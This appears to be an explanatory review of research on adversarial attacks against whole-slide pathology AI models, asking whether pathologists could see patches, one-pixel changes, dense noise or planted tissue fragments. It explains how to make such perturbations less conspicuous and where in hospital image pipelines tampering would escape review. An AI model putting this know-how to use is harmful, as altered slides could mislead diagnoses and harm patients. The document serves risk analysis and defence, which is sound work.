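# Can pathologists see adversarial manipulations in whole-slide images?

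## What is a whole-slide image, and what does it mean to attack one?

A whole-slide image is a digital scan of an entire glass slide of tissue, detailed enough for a pathologist to make a diagnosis from a screen instead of through a microscope. AI models can analyse the same scans to find tumours, sort cancers into subtypes or estimate how a patient will fare. As with other image-recognition systems, someone can change a model's result by making carefully chosen changes to an image's pixels, while leaving the picture much as it was. Researchers call such a deliberate change an adversarial perturbation. Whether a pathologist reviewing the slide would notice it depends on what changes in the image, how pathologists view slides, and whether the pathologist and the model are given the same copy of the file.

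### From glass to screen

In *Decoding (digital) histopathology*, Dammak, Caputo and colleagues (2026) describe how tissue becomes an image. Laboratory staff fix the specimen in a formaldehyde solution, embed it in paraffin wax and cut sections 2 to 5 micrometres thick. Sections this thin are almost transparent, so staff stain them, usually with haematoxylin and eosin, which turn cell nuclei blue-purple and most of the surrounding material pink. They then cover each section with a thin sheet of glass and scan it. All of these steps can leave artefacts, such as folds in the tissue, air bubbles under the glass, uneven staining, and seams where a scanner has joined separate photographs of the slide. These artefacts rarely stop a pathologist from reaching a diagnosis, but because few slides are free of them, a deliberate alteration would have to stand out from them to be noticed.

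Scanners typically record one pixel for every 0.25 or 0.5 micrometres of tissue. At the finer setting, a nucleus 8 micrometres across spans 32 pixels, and a piece of tissue 25 millimetres wide spans 100,000. Large samples can easily reach this size. Dammak and colleagues give figures of more than 100,000 by 100,000 pixels (ten billion in total) and over 10 gigabytes for a single slide. Each pixel holds three numbers, for red, green and blue, usually on a scale from 0 to 255. One step on this scale is called a grey level.

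No monitor can show ten billion pixels at once, so the file also holds lower-resolution copies of the slide, and the viewer loads whichever copy suits the zoom, much as an online map does. Pathologists start zoomed out, at the equivalent of a 2× or 4× microscope lens, to judge the architecture of the tissue and the borders of any tumour. They then zoom in to 20× or 40× to examine nuclei and dividing cells.

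### How a model reads a slide

A whole slide is too large for a typical AI model to process at once, so software first divides the image into small squares, or tiles. Ghaffari Laleh, Truhn and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial attacks and adversarial robustness in computational pathology*, used tiles of 512 by 512 pixels at 0.5 micrometres per pixel, so each covered a square of tissue about a quarter of a millimetre wide. A slide 25 millimetres square would give about 9,500 tiles before the software discards empty background. The team drew 100 tiles at random from each slide, had a model classify each one, and averaged the predictions into a single result.

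Averaging treats all tiles alike, which suits a slide badly if the tumour fills only one corner of it. Many slide-level models work differently. A large pre-trained network, often a "foundation model" that has already learned from a vast stock of pathology images, turns each tile into a list of numbers, its features. (The two main networks that Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues tested produce 2,048 and 768 numbers per tile.) A smaller network then gives each tile a weight, adds up the weighted features, and passes the sum to a classifier. In symbols:

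z = a₁h₁ + a₂h₂ + … + aₖhₖ

Here h₁ represents the features of the first tile, a₁ is its weight, and k is the number of tiles. The weights add up to one, and the classifier receives only z. This weighting is usually called attention. When a model averages 100 tile predictions, each between 0 and 1, a single tile can move the result by at most 0.01. Attention removes this limit because the model may put most of the weight on a few tiles.

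### What counts as an attack

Let x be an image, written as a long list of pixel values. An altered version is

x' = x + δ

where δ (delta) is the perturbation, the list of amounts by which each value goes up or down. Where δ is zero the image stays as it was. On the usual definition, which Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues adopt, the attack succeeds if the model puts x in one class and x' in another. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Universal and transferable attacks on pathology foundation models using microscopic perturbations*, went after an earlier stage. Their δ pushes a tile's features as far as possible from the original ones, with no particular wrong answer in view, and the errors follow in whatever classifier relies on those features.

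An attacker who hopes to go unnoticed wants δ to be small. Two common measures of its size are L0 and L-infinity. L0 is the number of pixels that change by any amount. L-infinity is the largest change to any single pixel value, however many pixels change. Papers that use L-infinity normally cap it at a value called epsilon (ε), so that no pixel value may move up or down by more than ε.

Researchers report epsilon on different scales. Many programs divide pixel values by 255 before passing an image to a model, so the values run from 0 to 1 and a change of 8 grey levels becomes 8/255, or about 0.031. Wang and colleagues report an epsilon of 20, which makes sense only as grey levels and equals about 0.078 on the 0 to 1 scale. Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues ran most of their attacks at strengths between 0.00025 and 0.0015. If those figures are on the 0 to 1 scale, the strongest is 0.38 of one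 grey level. An ordinary image file stores only whole grey levels, so rounding would erase such a change. The attack could still work if it altered the values in the computer's memory just before they entered the model, but the change would never reach a pathologist's screen.

The attacks fall into three families:

- An adversarial patch changes one compact region, in which pixels may take any value at all.
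- A sparse perturbation changes one or a few separate pixels, each possibly by a large amount.
- A dense perturbation changes all or most of the pixels in a tile, each by no more than a small epsilon.

Dense perturbations therefore have a high L0 and a low L-infinity, while patches and sparse perturbations have the reverse. Neither measure reliably distinguishes a patch from a sparse perturbation. For example, 400 altered pixels have an L0 of 400 whether they form a 20-by-20 square or are scattered across the tile, though a viewer may well perceive the two differently.

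Much of the pathology literature uses "patch" to mean a tile, so a sentence about "patch-level" results may have nothing to do with adversarial patches. Dammak and colleagues write of "patches or tiles", and Wang and colleagues use "patch" both for the squares of tissue in their dataset and when discussing patch-based attacks. It is safest to call the square of tissue a tile and use "patch" only for the attack.

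How well an attack works also depends on what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker can see the model's internal parameters and calculate which changes will most increase its error, while in a black-box attack the parameters are hidden. Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues compared several methods on the same tiles at the same strength of 0.0015. A standard white-box method changed a conventional network's prediction on 50% of tiles, while a black-box method that places square-shaped changes at random positions changed it on 24%.

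Keeping a model secret therefore helps, though perhaps less than a hospital would like. Wang and colleagues used one foundation model to build a fixed noise pattern, then added it to tiles classified by other models. The pattern worsened the performance of six other foundation models and two networks of an older design. On one public dataset, the accuracy of one of the older networks fell from 92.75% to 46.89%. However, these figures are for individual tiles, and a slide-level result draws on many tiles.

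### Who could alter a slide, and where

A perturbation has no effect until someone gets it into the image data. *The ethical challenges of artificial intelligence‐driven digital pathology* gives a simplified scheme in which images go from the scanner to a server and then to the pathologist's workstation, with a separate branch that exports anonymised slides for research. Real installations have more steps. Most scanners write files in their makers' own formats, as *Lossy DICOM conversion may affect AI performance* points out, so a hospital that wants DICOM, the common standard for medical images, may need software to convert them. The archive then sends images to viewers and analysis tools. An AI product may add another transfer. In *Unleashing the potential of AI for pathology*, Asif, Rajpoot and colleagues (2023) describe arrangements in which hospitals send slides to a cloud service for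 processing. At each of these steps, some program has permission to open the file, and often to write a new one.

Clunie (2024), in *Medical Image Integrity Issues*, notes that many attacks on hospital systems come from insiders, who may be incompetent, compromised or malicious. Clunie, who edits the DICOM standard, adds that an AI tool running inside the hospital is also foreign code. According to the *HIMSS-SIIM Enterprise Imaging Community White Papers*, carelessly configuring sound standards can expose imaging systems to both insiders and outsiders. For example, older versions of the Orthanc medical image server did not require a login by default when remote access was on, which could have let an attacker "modify records", according to *Orthanc Server*, a security advisory from the US government agency CISA.

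In radiology, Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019) showed in *CT-GAN* that they could intercept and alter a CT scan on its way from a hospital's scanner to its archive. They had the hospital's permission and used a scan of a medical dummy. They list the archive server, the radiologist's computer and the viewing software as other places where tampering could happen, and give motives that range from insurance fraud to sabotaging research. Their forgeries added or removed signs of lung cancer to mislead doctors, and they also misled a lung-screening model. Most adversarial perturbations have a different aim, since someone who attacks only the model would prefer that the doctor see nothing unusual.

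A pathologist's chance of noticing an attack may depend more on when the image is altered than on how its pixels change. If the change happens before the image reaches the archive, the viewer and the model both load the altered file, so the pathologist could see the alteration. If it happens later, in the copy sent to the cloud or in the tiles just before the model reads them, the pathologist sees the original image and can't spot the change, however skilled they are. An experiment that shows altered images to specialists tests only the first case.

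None of these works reports an attack on a real patient's pathology slide. Mirsky and colleagues scanned a dummy, CISA describes a vulnerability but no break-in, and the two sets of pathology attacks ran on research datasets. Asif and colleagues call adversarial attacks "less likely" for healthcare models than the small accidental variations that come from staining and scanning. That seems a fair guess, but the lack of reported cases supports it only modestly. Clunie says that hospitals usually trust that transport and storage are reliable, and rarely use checks such as hashes (digital fingerprints) and signatures to see whether a file has changed. A laboratory that never checks could miss an attack. Laboratories do worry about security in general, which was a main subject of a digital pathology roundtable published by CAP TODAY (2026), along with the difficulty of vetting new vendors and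 instruments.

### What "detectable" can mean

Claims that an attack is invisible, or that an expert would spot it, often leave out what the expert has to do. At least four tasks are possible, and they differ a good deal in difficulty.

The easiest way to spot a manipulation is to compare the altered image with the original side by side. Wang and colleagues describe their attacked images as almost indistinguishable from the originals, and support this with paired pictures. A pathologist who cannot tell the two apart in this comparison is unlikely to spot the manipulation without the original. But one who can might still miss it in routine work, where there is no original to compare.

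Without the original for comparison, a viewer has to judge from a single image whether someone has altered it. Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues showed a doctor tiles attacked at many strengths, without revealing which was which, and asked whether noise was detectable in each. This is closer to practice, but the doctor knew the question was about noise and had only a small tile to inspect at a time, while a pathologist has a slide of ten billion pixels.

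Noticing an alteration is harder without a prompt, when the pathologist is trying to make a diagnosis, nobody has mentioned tampering, and a strange spot could be dirt or a staining fault. Mirsky and colleagues tested the prompted and unprompted conditions separately. They had radiologists read scans first without any warning and again after an explanation of the attack. The warning reduced the radiologists' errors but did not eliminate them.

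Last, "detection" sometimes means that the pathologist still reaches the correct diagnosis, which does not require seeing the alteration. A faint dense perturbation may leave every nucleus legible, so that a pathologist misses it but still diagnoses the tumour correctly and overrules the model. A pathologist can also notice an odd mark, attribute it to the scanner and accept the model's wrong result.

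A pathologist's correct diagnosis protects the patient only when the pathologist and the model are answering the same question, and increasingly they are not. Asif and colleagues mention models that predict a tumour's molecular status from its appearance alone, a task at which pathologists have little more than a "gut feeling". Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues make a similar point about predicting response to therapy, which a pathologist could not check directly. With such a model, a pathologist could name the cancer correctly and still be unable to tell from the slide that the model's prediction was wrong.

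## How do adversarial patches and sparse pixel changes differ in size and visibility?

A pathologist who cannot check a model's prediction against the tissue would have to notice the manipulation itself to detect an attack. Adversarial patches and sparse perturbations both change few pixels, but may change them a lot. The altered pixels in a patch are adjacent, so they form an object with an outline and a size that a viewer can compare with the surrounding cells. A sparse perturbation leaves separate dots, each a quarter of a micrometre wide at the finer scanning resolution. Whether anyone can see these dots depends largely on their colour.

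### Why a patch looks like an object

An attacker makes a patch by choosing a region of the image and using a program to adjust its pixels until the model gives a wrong answer. The basic attack doesn't restrict the pixels to tissue-like colours, so the patch tends to be a block of clashing colours with a hard edge.

In *Attacking CNNs in Histopathology with SNAP*, a two-page student abstract from the 2024 AAAI conference on artificial intelligence, Kumar, Sharma and Narayan write that patches are often visible and therefore "suspicious and easy to detect" for a person who checks the model's work. They offer this as background, without a test or a citation, and are referring to earlier attacks, most of which used a single patch over roughly 5 to 10% of the image. Their own attack, SNAP, is meant to be harder to notice. It splits the patch into several roughly cell-shaped pieces and restricts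 their colours to those already in the image. The pieces start out in the image's median colour, which is pink for these stained tiles.

The team tested SNAP on a public collection of lymph-node tiles, with 8,000 for training and 2,000 for validation. Each tile measures 64 by 64 pixels and is labelled by whether its central 32-by-32 square contains any metastatic tumour. The team enlarged the tiles to 224 by 224 pixels and trained ResNet50, a widely used image-recognition network, to predict the label. The model classified 96.28% of the training tiles and 89.35% of the validation tiles correctly. Adding the patch reduced accuracy from 96.28% to 69.0%. Since 96.28% is the training accuracy, Kumar and colleagues seem to have tested the attack on tiles the model had already learned from. They give no figure for attacked validation tiles.

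The fall of 27 percentage points probably understates the patch's effect on tiles with cancer. The patch pushes the model towards "no metastasis", which is already the right answer for every tumour-free tile, so only tiles containing tumour can turn from right to wrong. If half the tiles contained tumour, the patch would have hidden it in a little over half of those. The abstract doesn't give the actual proportion. It also omits the size of the SNAP pieces, so it is unclear how much of a tile an attacker had to cover to get this result.

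Kumar and colleagues also do not report showing the altered tiles to anyone. In the abstract, they treat ordinary patches as easy to spot and cell-shaped pink pieces as less so. Both beliefs about human vision are plausible but untested.

### Would the same patch stand out on a slide?

On a 64-by-64-pixel image, a patch covering 5 to 10% of the area is a square 14 to 20 pixels wide. The viewer takes in the whole image at a glance, so the patch is easy to notice.

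At the same percentages, a patch on a 224-by-224-pixel tile scanned at 0.25 micrometres per pixel is 50 to 71 pixels wide. That is about 13 to 18 micrometres, roughly the width of two nuclei side by side. At full magnification, on a monitor whose pixels are a quarter of a millimetre wide, the patch would be more than a centimetre across. A pathologist looking at that part of the slide would very likely see it if it had the usual clashing colours.

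But a slide 100,000 pixels wide and equally tall has room for nearly 200,000 tiles of this size, and a 71-pixel patch covers about half a millionth of its area. When the whole slide is in view, the patch is only a dot. Evidence from small images is therefore of very little use for judging whether patches are easy to detect on a whole slide, though the claim is reasonable for someone already looking at the right tile at high magnification.

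Visibility also depends on how many tiles are altered. Kumar and colleagues train one patch on many images, so its pieces land in the same places in every tile. In one tile they might look like a few odd cells, but across several hundred neighbouring tiles the same cells would recur at regular intervals, which does not happen in real tissue. An attacker who has to alter much of a slide to change the result therefore risks someone noticing the pattern, and tests on single tiles cannot measure that risk.

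Enlarging the images raises another doubt about whether the result applies to slides. Going from 64 to 224 pixels on each side turns each original pixel into about 12. Kumar and colleagues do not specify whether they added the patch before or after this step. If they added it afterwards, the patch may contain detail too fine for the original file to store, so a version saved into the slide would be coarser than the one they tested.

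A viewer can also see a patch and mistake it for dirt, which is consistent with the "easy to detect" claim. *Filtered-ViT* (2025), which proposes a defence against patches, cites research on medical images suggesting that patch-like noise can resemble natural artefacts such as obstructions or scanner defects.

### One yellow pixel

One-pixel attacks reached pathology fairly recently. In *Model Fooling Attacks Against Medical Imaging*, Sipola, Puuska and Kokkonen (2020) surveyed ways of misleading medical models and listed one patch study from medicine but no one-pixel attack. The same researchers and a colleague soon carried one out in *One-Pixel Attack Deceives Computer-Assisted Diagnosis of Cancer* (Korpihalkola, Sipola and colleagues, 2020). They cut breast slides from TUPAC16, a public research competition, into tiles of 64 by 64 pixels and attacked IBM's publicly available MAX breast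 cancer detector.

Despite its name, this model only scores each tile from 0 to 1 for the presence of a mitosis, or dividing cell. Frequent mitoses suggest a fast-growing tumour. The team kept only tiles that the model classified correctly and confidently, with scores of at least 0.9 for tiles with a mitosis and at most 0.1 for normal ones. The attack was black-box and used only the model's score. A search program tried many single-pixel changes, kept the most effective, and varied them over repeated rounds.

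The paper's main result is a 91% success rate at hiding mitoses. Changing one of a tile's 4,096 pixels brought the score below 0.5 in 3,407 of 3,749 tiles. The median score fell from 0.96 to 0.14, and 895 tiles scored below 0.05. The 91% rate excludes another 1,594 tiles on which the search stalled in its first round, which the team also regards as failures. With those included, the attack succeeded on about 64% of tiles.

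Creating a false mitosis was much harder. Korpihalkola and colleagues tried 80,725 normal tiles, and the search got beyond its first round on only 205. They report that 173 of these (84%) ended with a score above 0.5, but also that the median score for the same 205 tiles was 0.31. These figures cannot both be right, because if most of the scores exceeded 0.5, the median would too. Even if the count of 173 is correct, it is only 0.2% of the tiles tried. This kind of attack would mainly make a tumour look less active than it is.

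The team attacked tiles one at a time, each 16 micrometres wide if the scan had 0.25 micrometres per pixel. The experiment therefore does not fully support the abstract's claim that changing one pixel of a whole-slide image can reverse the automatic diagnosis. If the model had found thirty mitoses on a slide, an attacker would need to change about thirty pixels to try to hide them all, and the attack would fail on some.

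Of these pixels, 2,214 were pure yellow, with red and green at 255 and blue at zero. Another 122 were white, and the rest were yellow with slightly more blue. The purples and pinks of stained tissue contain a lot of blue, so pure yellow is very unlike them.

The pixel's isolation is also unnatural. A microscope lens blurs even the tiniest real speck over a few tenths of a micrometre, so at 0.25 micrometres per pixel, some of its colour would spill into neighbouring pixels. A yellow pixel whose neighbours are entirely unaffected cannot be dust or stain. A faulty element in the scanner's sensor could produce one, though it would probably leave similar marks at regular intervals elsewhere on the slide. Only someone who zooms in far enough to study the pixel can use these clues. At full magnification on the monitor described above, the pixel is a dot a quarter of a millimetre wide. A person who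 happens to be looking there can see a bright dot of this size against a dark nucleus.

Korpihalkola and colleagues are inconsistent about how visible the altered pixel is. They write early on that the original and altered images "might be indistinguishable" to a person, but later that the pixel may be somewhat prominent and easy to detect. They report no test of this with pathologists or anyone else. They add that an attacker could alter the pixel just before the analysis, so the pathologist would never see it.

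### The cost of a more natural colour

In a follow-up, Korpihalkola, Sipola and Kokkonen, in *Color-Optimized One-Pixel Attack Against Digital Pathology Images*, concede that the yellow pixels were easy to spot, though less so from a distance. They therefore changed what the search program was trying to minimise. In the attack that hides mitoses, the new quantity was

cost = 0.6 × g + 0.4 × h

Here g is the model's mitosis score after the change, and h measures how far the new pixel's colour is from the average colour of its eight neighbours. To calculate h, the program takes the differences in red, green and blue on a 0 to 1 scale, squares them, averages the squares and takes the square root. If the neighbours average a dull purple (red 140, green 80 and blue 150, out of 255), pure yellow has an h of about 0.58, and a brown with red and green at 100 and blue at zero has an h of about 0.35.

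The most successful attacks used browns of this sort, which are less glaring than yellow and closer to the reds and purples of stained tissue. The changes are still large, and in the example the blue value differs from its surroundings by 150 grey levels.

The less conspicuous changes were also much less effective. Across 1,771 attacked tiles containing a mitosis, the median score fell only from 0.98 to 0.94. The lowest tenth of tiles scored 0.12 or less after the attack and the lowest fifth scored 0.67 or less, so between 10 and 20% must have fallen below 0.5, compared with about 64% in the earlier experiment. The attack failed completely in the opposite direction, as none of 2,849 normal tiles reached 0.5. On those tiles, the program mostly chose black pixels next to other dark ones. The team admits that the surroundings make the pixel noticeable in one printed example.

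Colour alone does not explain the loss. Under the formula, a yellow pixel that cut the score from 0.96 to 0.14 would reduce the first term by 0.49 and add only about 0.23 for its colour, so it should have beaten an unchanged tile. The search seldom found such a pixel, which suggests that other settings, several of which also differed between the two papers, contributed to the poor results. Making the colour more natural does weaken the attack, but these experiments do not show by how much.

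Korpihalkola and colleagues call it infeasible, or at least cumbersome, for a human to see the modified pixel, but they don't report testing this with outside viewers. They chose the 0.6 and 0.4 weights, apparently by eye, because these hid the pixels best. In the printed pairs of images, a circle marks the altered pixel, so readers can't try to find it unaided.

*Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2019) shows how visible two attacks are on an ordinary photograph. The first changes only 0.04% of the pixels, but the changes are plain to see. It sets each colour channel to either 0 or 255, which allows only eight extreme colours, including pure yellow. The second changes 2.7% of the pixels, nearly 70 times as many, yet the photograph looks almost untouched. This attack adjusts a pixel's brightness and keeps its hue roughly the same. It allows larger adjustments where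 neighbouring pixels already vary, and none in areas of uniform colour or along straight horizontal and vertical edges, where they would be easy to see. These restrictions reduced its success rate to between 50 and 70% on standard models.

On a 224-by-224 tile, 0.04% of the pixels would be 20 and 2.7% would be 1,355. If the same principles hold for tissue, the 20 would be easier to notice than the 1,355. A nucleus with coarse, clumped chromatin should hide altered pixels better than blank glass or a smooth band of pink collagen. None of these studies tested this on stained slides.

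Standard measures of image quality are a poor substitute for such a test. Morshed, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack*, who analysed 32 studies, list what a good evaluation should report. For visibility they name two formulas, known as PSNR and SSIM, and no human viewers. PSNR, or peak signal-to-noise ratio, depends on the squared error averaged over every pixel (the mean squared error, or MSE):

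PSNR = 10 × log₁₀(255² / MSE)

Changing one pixel of a 64-by-64 tile from black to white, the largest change possible for a pixel, gives an MSE of 255²/4,096 and a PSNR of 10 × log₁₀(4,096), or about 36 decibels. Photographs compressed to an acceptable quality often have about the same PSNR. The PSNR is high despite the glaring dot because the formula averages the error over all 4,096 pixels, and it would be even higher on a larger tile.

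Small tiles may also make the attack look more effective than it would be on larger images. According to Morshed and colleagues, one-pixel attacks work better on low-resolution images, where each pixel holds more of the information, and the field relies too much on a narrow range of simple datasets. Results on larger medical images are mixed. Tsai, Lin and Lee (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks on Medical Image Classification*, attacked skin images, chest X-rays and other scans, all resized to 224 by 224 pixels, and report that they could change the model's answer for most of them. In contrast, *Digital Watermarking as an Adversarial Attack on Medical Image Analysis* cites tests on lung-screening images in which a one-pixel attack reduced accuracy by only 2 to 3%, while a dense attack reduced it by 36%. The 91% from the breast tiles therefore applies to one mitosis detector, and other models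 may be much harder to mislead with one pixel.

Resizing further complicates the claim. Tsai and colleagues used skin images that were originally 600 by 450 pixels, so one pixel in the resized copy corresponds to about five in the original. An attacker working on the original file would have to change several pixels to produce the same effect.

### When a limit on pixels still allows ten thousand

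Researchers also use L0 more loosely, as a cap on the share of pixels that an attack may change. In *Now You See It, Now You Don't*, Foote, Asif and colleagues (2021) trained a model to recognise breast tumour in tiles of 224 by 224 pixels at 0.25 micrometres per pixel. Tiles with at least five tumour cells counted as positive and tiles with none as negative, and the model classified 89% of tiles correctly. The L0 version of their white-box attack calculated how strongly each pixel affected the model's error and changed only the most influential pixels. Changing 20% of the pixels consistently made the model give wrong answers.

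Twenty per cent of such a tile is 10,035 pixels. Changing that many pixels and changing the one yellow pixel are both "L0 attacks", but the first alters ten thousand times as many pixels, and the two would not look alike. If the 10,035 pixels were scattered at random, 83% of them would touch at least one other altered pixel, since the chance that all eight neighbours are unaltered is 0.8⁸, or 17%. A viewer would see a grainy texture instead of isolated dots. In practice, the most influential pixels may well cluster around nuclei. The 20% figure is also the point at which the attack worked consistently, so some tiles may have needed fewer changes.

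It is uncertain how coarse this texture would be, because an L0 limit restricts how many pixels change but not how much each one changes. Foote and colleagues do not report the size of these changes in grey levels. They do report that when every pixel could change, a limit of half a grey level was enough to mislead the model on every tile they attacked. Half a level is the smallest change that can survive rounding, and it becomes one whole level in the saved image. A model misled by such small changes might not need large ones when only 20% of the pixels are altered, so the altered tile could look normal or like a noisy photograph. The team asked one pathologist to label some attacked tiles, but they don't specify whether any came from the L0 version.

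The result shows that an attacker could change the model's output while leaving four-fifths of a tile untouched. It is weak evidence about sparse attacks in general, and it gives no reason to think that altering a few pixels would change this tumour model's output.

### Changes that a pathologist sees and ignores

An alteration doesn't have to be invisible if it looks like something pathologists have learned to disregard. One example is a fragment of tissue from another patient or specimen. Pathologists call these fragments floaters when they get onto a slide from a dirty instrument or a shared water bath. In *Tissue contamination challenges the credibility of machine learning models*, Irmakci, Nateghi and colleagues (2023) studied how such fragments affect slide-level models. Northwestern University's *When lab trained AI meets the real world mistakes can happen* (2024), which reports that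 the work later appeared in *Modern Pathology*, likens the effect to a person distracted by "a bright, shiny object".

The team trained three models on placenta slides and a fourth to find cancer in prostate biopsies. All four used attention to weight their tiles. The contaminants were tiles from nine other slides, including slides of bladder, blood, colon, skin and umbilical cord. The team converted these tiles to features and added them to the patient's own features, leaving the patient's tissue unchanged.

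Small amounts of other tissue were enough to cause errors. A model for detecting diseased blood vessels in the placenta started with a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on diseased and healthy cases) of 0.74. Adding one tile of prostate for every hundred tiles of placenta lowered this to 0.69, and adding ten lowered it to close to 0.5, the level of guesswork. In another model, which estimated how far a pregnancy had progressed, adding 30 tiles of bladder per hundred of placenta raised the average error from 1.66 to 6.87 weeks. In the blood-vessel model, adding bladder led to false alarms, while adding blood led to missed disease.

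The prostate model gave the most extreme result. It initially raised false alarms on 20 of 314 cancer-free cases. Adding ten randomly chosen bladder tiles for every hundred prostate tiles increased this to about 51. The team then added to every case the ten bladder tiles that received the most attention from the model, and the model wrongly reported cancer in 306 of 316. These ten tiles came from a low-grade bladder tumour and looked unremarkable for that diagnosis. The paper gives their combined area as 0.033 square millimetres. Its stated tile size and magnification imply about 0.14, but either area is small compared with that of the average contaminant, about 1 square millimetre.

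Choosing the ten tiles required access to the model's attention weights, so the 97% false-alarm rate is closer to the result of a deliberate attack than of a laboratory accident. Random contamination did much less harm, but the foreign tissue often received more than its share of attention. With 20 foreign tiles for every 100 of the patient's, a model that ignored tissue type would give the foreign tiles a sixth of the weight, and several contaminants received more. In one prostate case, three of the four tiles with the highest weights were bladder, which left less weight for the patient's own tissue. High attention did not always lead to errors. The pregnancy model gave a lot of weight to umbilical cord without losing much accuracy.

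Pathologists have good reasons to discount such fragments. Studies have found floaters, which are pieces of foreign tissue, on up to 3% of slides. Trainees in the United States learn to recognise normal tissue at the first of five levels of competence and to spot problems such as floaters at the second. A pathologist who finds a piece of prostate among placental tissue should realise that it doesn't belong to the patient and ignore it. Recorded mistakes are rare. Irmakci and colleagues cite only one floater case among 276 legal claims against pathologists between 2004 and 2010. They also cite an estimate that 0.4% of contaminants carry a high risk of misdiagnosis. At their own institution, which handles a million slides a year, that would mean about 120 dangerous slides a year.

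This is indirect evidence that pathologists would overlook a planted fragment. No pathologist could have reviewed the contaminated cases, because the team combined lists of features and never produced an image of a contaminated slide. A real floater has its own outline and often lies in a gap or at the edge of the specimen, so someone pasting one into a slide would have to reproduce these details. A pathologist might also recognise the same fragment if it appeared on several patients' slides.

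A patch could also be mistaken for dust, ink or a fold, though it doesn't closely match any of them. Dust and marker ink usually lie on top of the cover glass, well above the tissue, so they look blurred in a sharp scan. Ink also covers a much larger area than any patch discussed here. A fold is a dark band where the tissue has doubled over, and the pattern of the tissue continues into it. A patch of computed noise has crisp pixels and none of these features, so it would look out of place at high magnification. At lower magnification the difference would be easy to miss. The cell-shaped pieces that Kumar and colleagues propose would more likely pass for clumps of stain or damaged cells.

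Artefacts of this kind can mislead models even when there is no attacker. Irmakci and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers digitally imitated threads, folds, marker ink and blur, and tile-level models made more errors as the imitations became more severe. An attacker's imitation artefact might therefore confuse the model, and a pathologist who saw it could take it for an ordinary flaw in the slide. A single yellow pixel couldn't be explained that way, but it's so small that few people would notice it.

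### The four kinds of change compared

The table assumes 0.25 micrometres per pixel. The patch covers 5 to 10% of a tile 224 pixels (56 micrometres) wide, which is the coverage Kumar and colleagues give for earlier attacks. The one-pixel row uses the 64-pixel tiles of Korpihalkola and colleagues, and the L0-limited row uses the result of Foote and colleagues. For dense changes, the lower strength is also from Foote and colleagues, and the higher is the 20 grey levels that Wang and colleagues used. The last column is a judgement based on size and colour, because none of the patch or one-pixel studies tested visibility with human readers.

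| Type of change | Share of tile | Strength in grey levels | Physical size | Likely appearance at full magnification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial patch | 5 to 10% | Up to 255 | A square 13 to 18 micrometres wide | A foreign object about two nuclei wide; pieces in tissue colours could pass for odd cells or clumps of stain |
| One pixel | 0.02% | Up to 255; about 150 in the blue channel for a brown pixel on purple tissue | 0.25 micrometres | A tiny bright dot if yellow; a faint speck if brown |
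| L0-limited | 20%, about 10,000 pixels | Not reported | Dots of 0.25 micrometres, possibly spread over all 56 micrometres of the tile | Anything from no visible change to coarse grain, depending on strength |
| Dense | Up to 100% | 1 to 20 | The whole tile, 56 micrometres wide | No visible change at 1 grey level; perhaps a slight texture at 20 |

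## What happens to a manipulation as the reader zooms in and out?

At full magnification, each altered pixel has its own screen pixel, but only a small part of the slide fits on the screen. For example, a slide 100,000 pixels wide and 80,000 high, scanned at 0.25 micrometres per pixel, covers 25 by 20 millimetres of glass and holds 8 billion pixels. A monitor with 3,840 by 2,160 pixels shows 8.3 million of them at a time, so a pathologist would need about 965 screenfuls to see the entire slide. To fit the slide on one screen, the viewing software has to shrink it by a factor of about 37 in each direction (80,000 divided by 2,160, because the height is the limiting dimension). Each screen pixel then represents about 1,370 pixels of the file and a square of tissue 9 micrometres wide, slightly more than a nucleus. Whether a manipulation remains in the shrunken image depends mostly on how many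 neighbouring pixels it changes and whether they change in the same direction.

### What averaging does

Software usually shrinks an image by averaging. If the viewer reduces the slide by a factor of n, each screen pixel y is the average of m = n² file pixels:

y = (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₘ) / m

A perturbation adds δ₁ to x₁, δ₂ to x₂ and so on, so y changes by the average of those amounts:

(δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δₘ) / m

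Suppose an attacker changes one pixel by 255 grey levels, the maximum. With the whole slide in view, each screen pixel averages 37² slide pixels, so the screen pixel changes by 255 divided by 37², or about 0.19 of a level. Screens normally work in whole grey levels, so the viewer rounds the result, which removes the change completely about four times in five. Otherwise, the average was close to a rounding point, and one screen pixel out of 8.3 million changes by a single level, which nobody would see.

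Some programs use a weighted average. OpenSlide, a free library for reading slide files, makes thumbnails with a Lanczos filter, which gives the most weight to pixels near the centre of each block. A pixel at the centre counts for about as much as in a plain average and the rest count for less, so 0.19 is close to the maximum. A cruder program might keep only one pixel in every 1,370. It would nearly always drop the altered pixel, but would occasionally show it at full strength.

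A patch stays visible longer as the reader zooms out because its pixels are adjacent. One 50 pixels wide, about the smallest of the single patches considered so far, shrinks to 1.4 screen pixels. Averaging also blends its clashing colours. If the values in each colour channel are spread evenly from 0 to 255, they average about 128, a dull grey. This still contrasts strongly with pale pink tissue, but at this zoom a nucleus is also a dark speck about one pixel wide, so the patch is one of many similar specks. A patch 224 pixels wide, which would fill a whole tile, becomes a grey square six pixels across. Someone looking straight at it could see it, but without the garish colours that make it so odd close up.

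Dense perturbations behave differently again, since some pixels go up and others go down. Assume that the changes are independent of one another, average zero and have a standard deviation of σ. The variances of independent quantities add up, so the sum of n² changes has a variance of n²σ² and a standard deviation of nσ. Dividing by n² to get the average leaves

σ / n

Zooming out by a factor of n weakens independent noise by a factor of n and a single altered pixel by a factor of n². Noise of 20 levels falls to about half a level when the whole slide is in view.

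The assumption of independence matters a great deal. If the noise comes in blocks b pixels wide, within which all pixels change by the same amount, each block counts as one value. There are then only (n/b)² independent values to average, and the standard deviation is about bσ/n. With blocks 8 pixels wide, noise of 20 levels falls only to about 4.3. Blocks much wider than n hardly shrink in strength at all, and neither does a uniform shift in colour. Even slight correlation has a large effect because a block of 1,370 pixels contains so many pairs. If r is the average correlation between two pixels in the block, the standard deviation is

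(σ / n) × √(1 + (m − 1)r)

With r at just 0.01, nearly four times as much noise remains as with r at zero.

An attacker's program calculates the changes to a tile together, so there is no reason to expect them to be independent. One black-box method that Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues tested changes whole squares at a time. If an attacker added the fixed noise pattern of Wang and colleagues to many neighbouring 224-pixel tiles, the pattern would repeat like a copied patch, and whatever remained of it after averaging would recur every six screen pixels.

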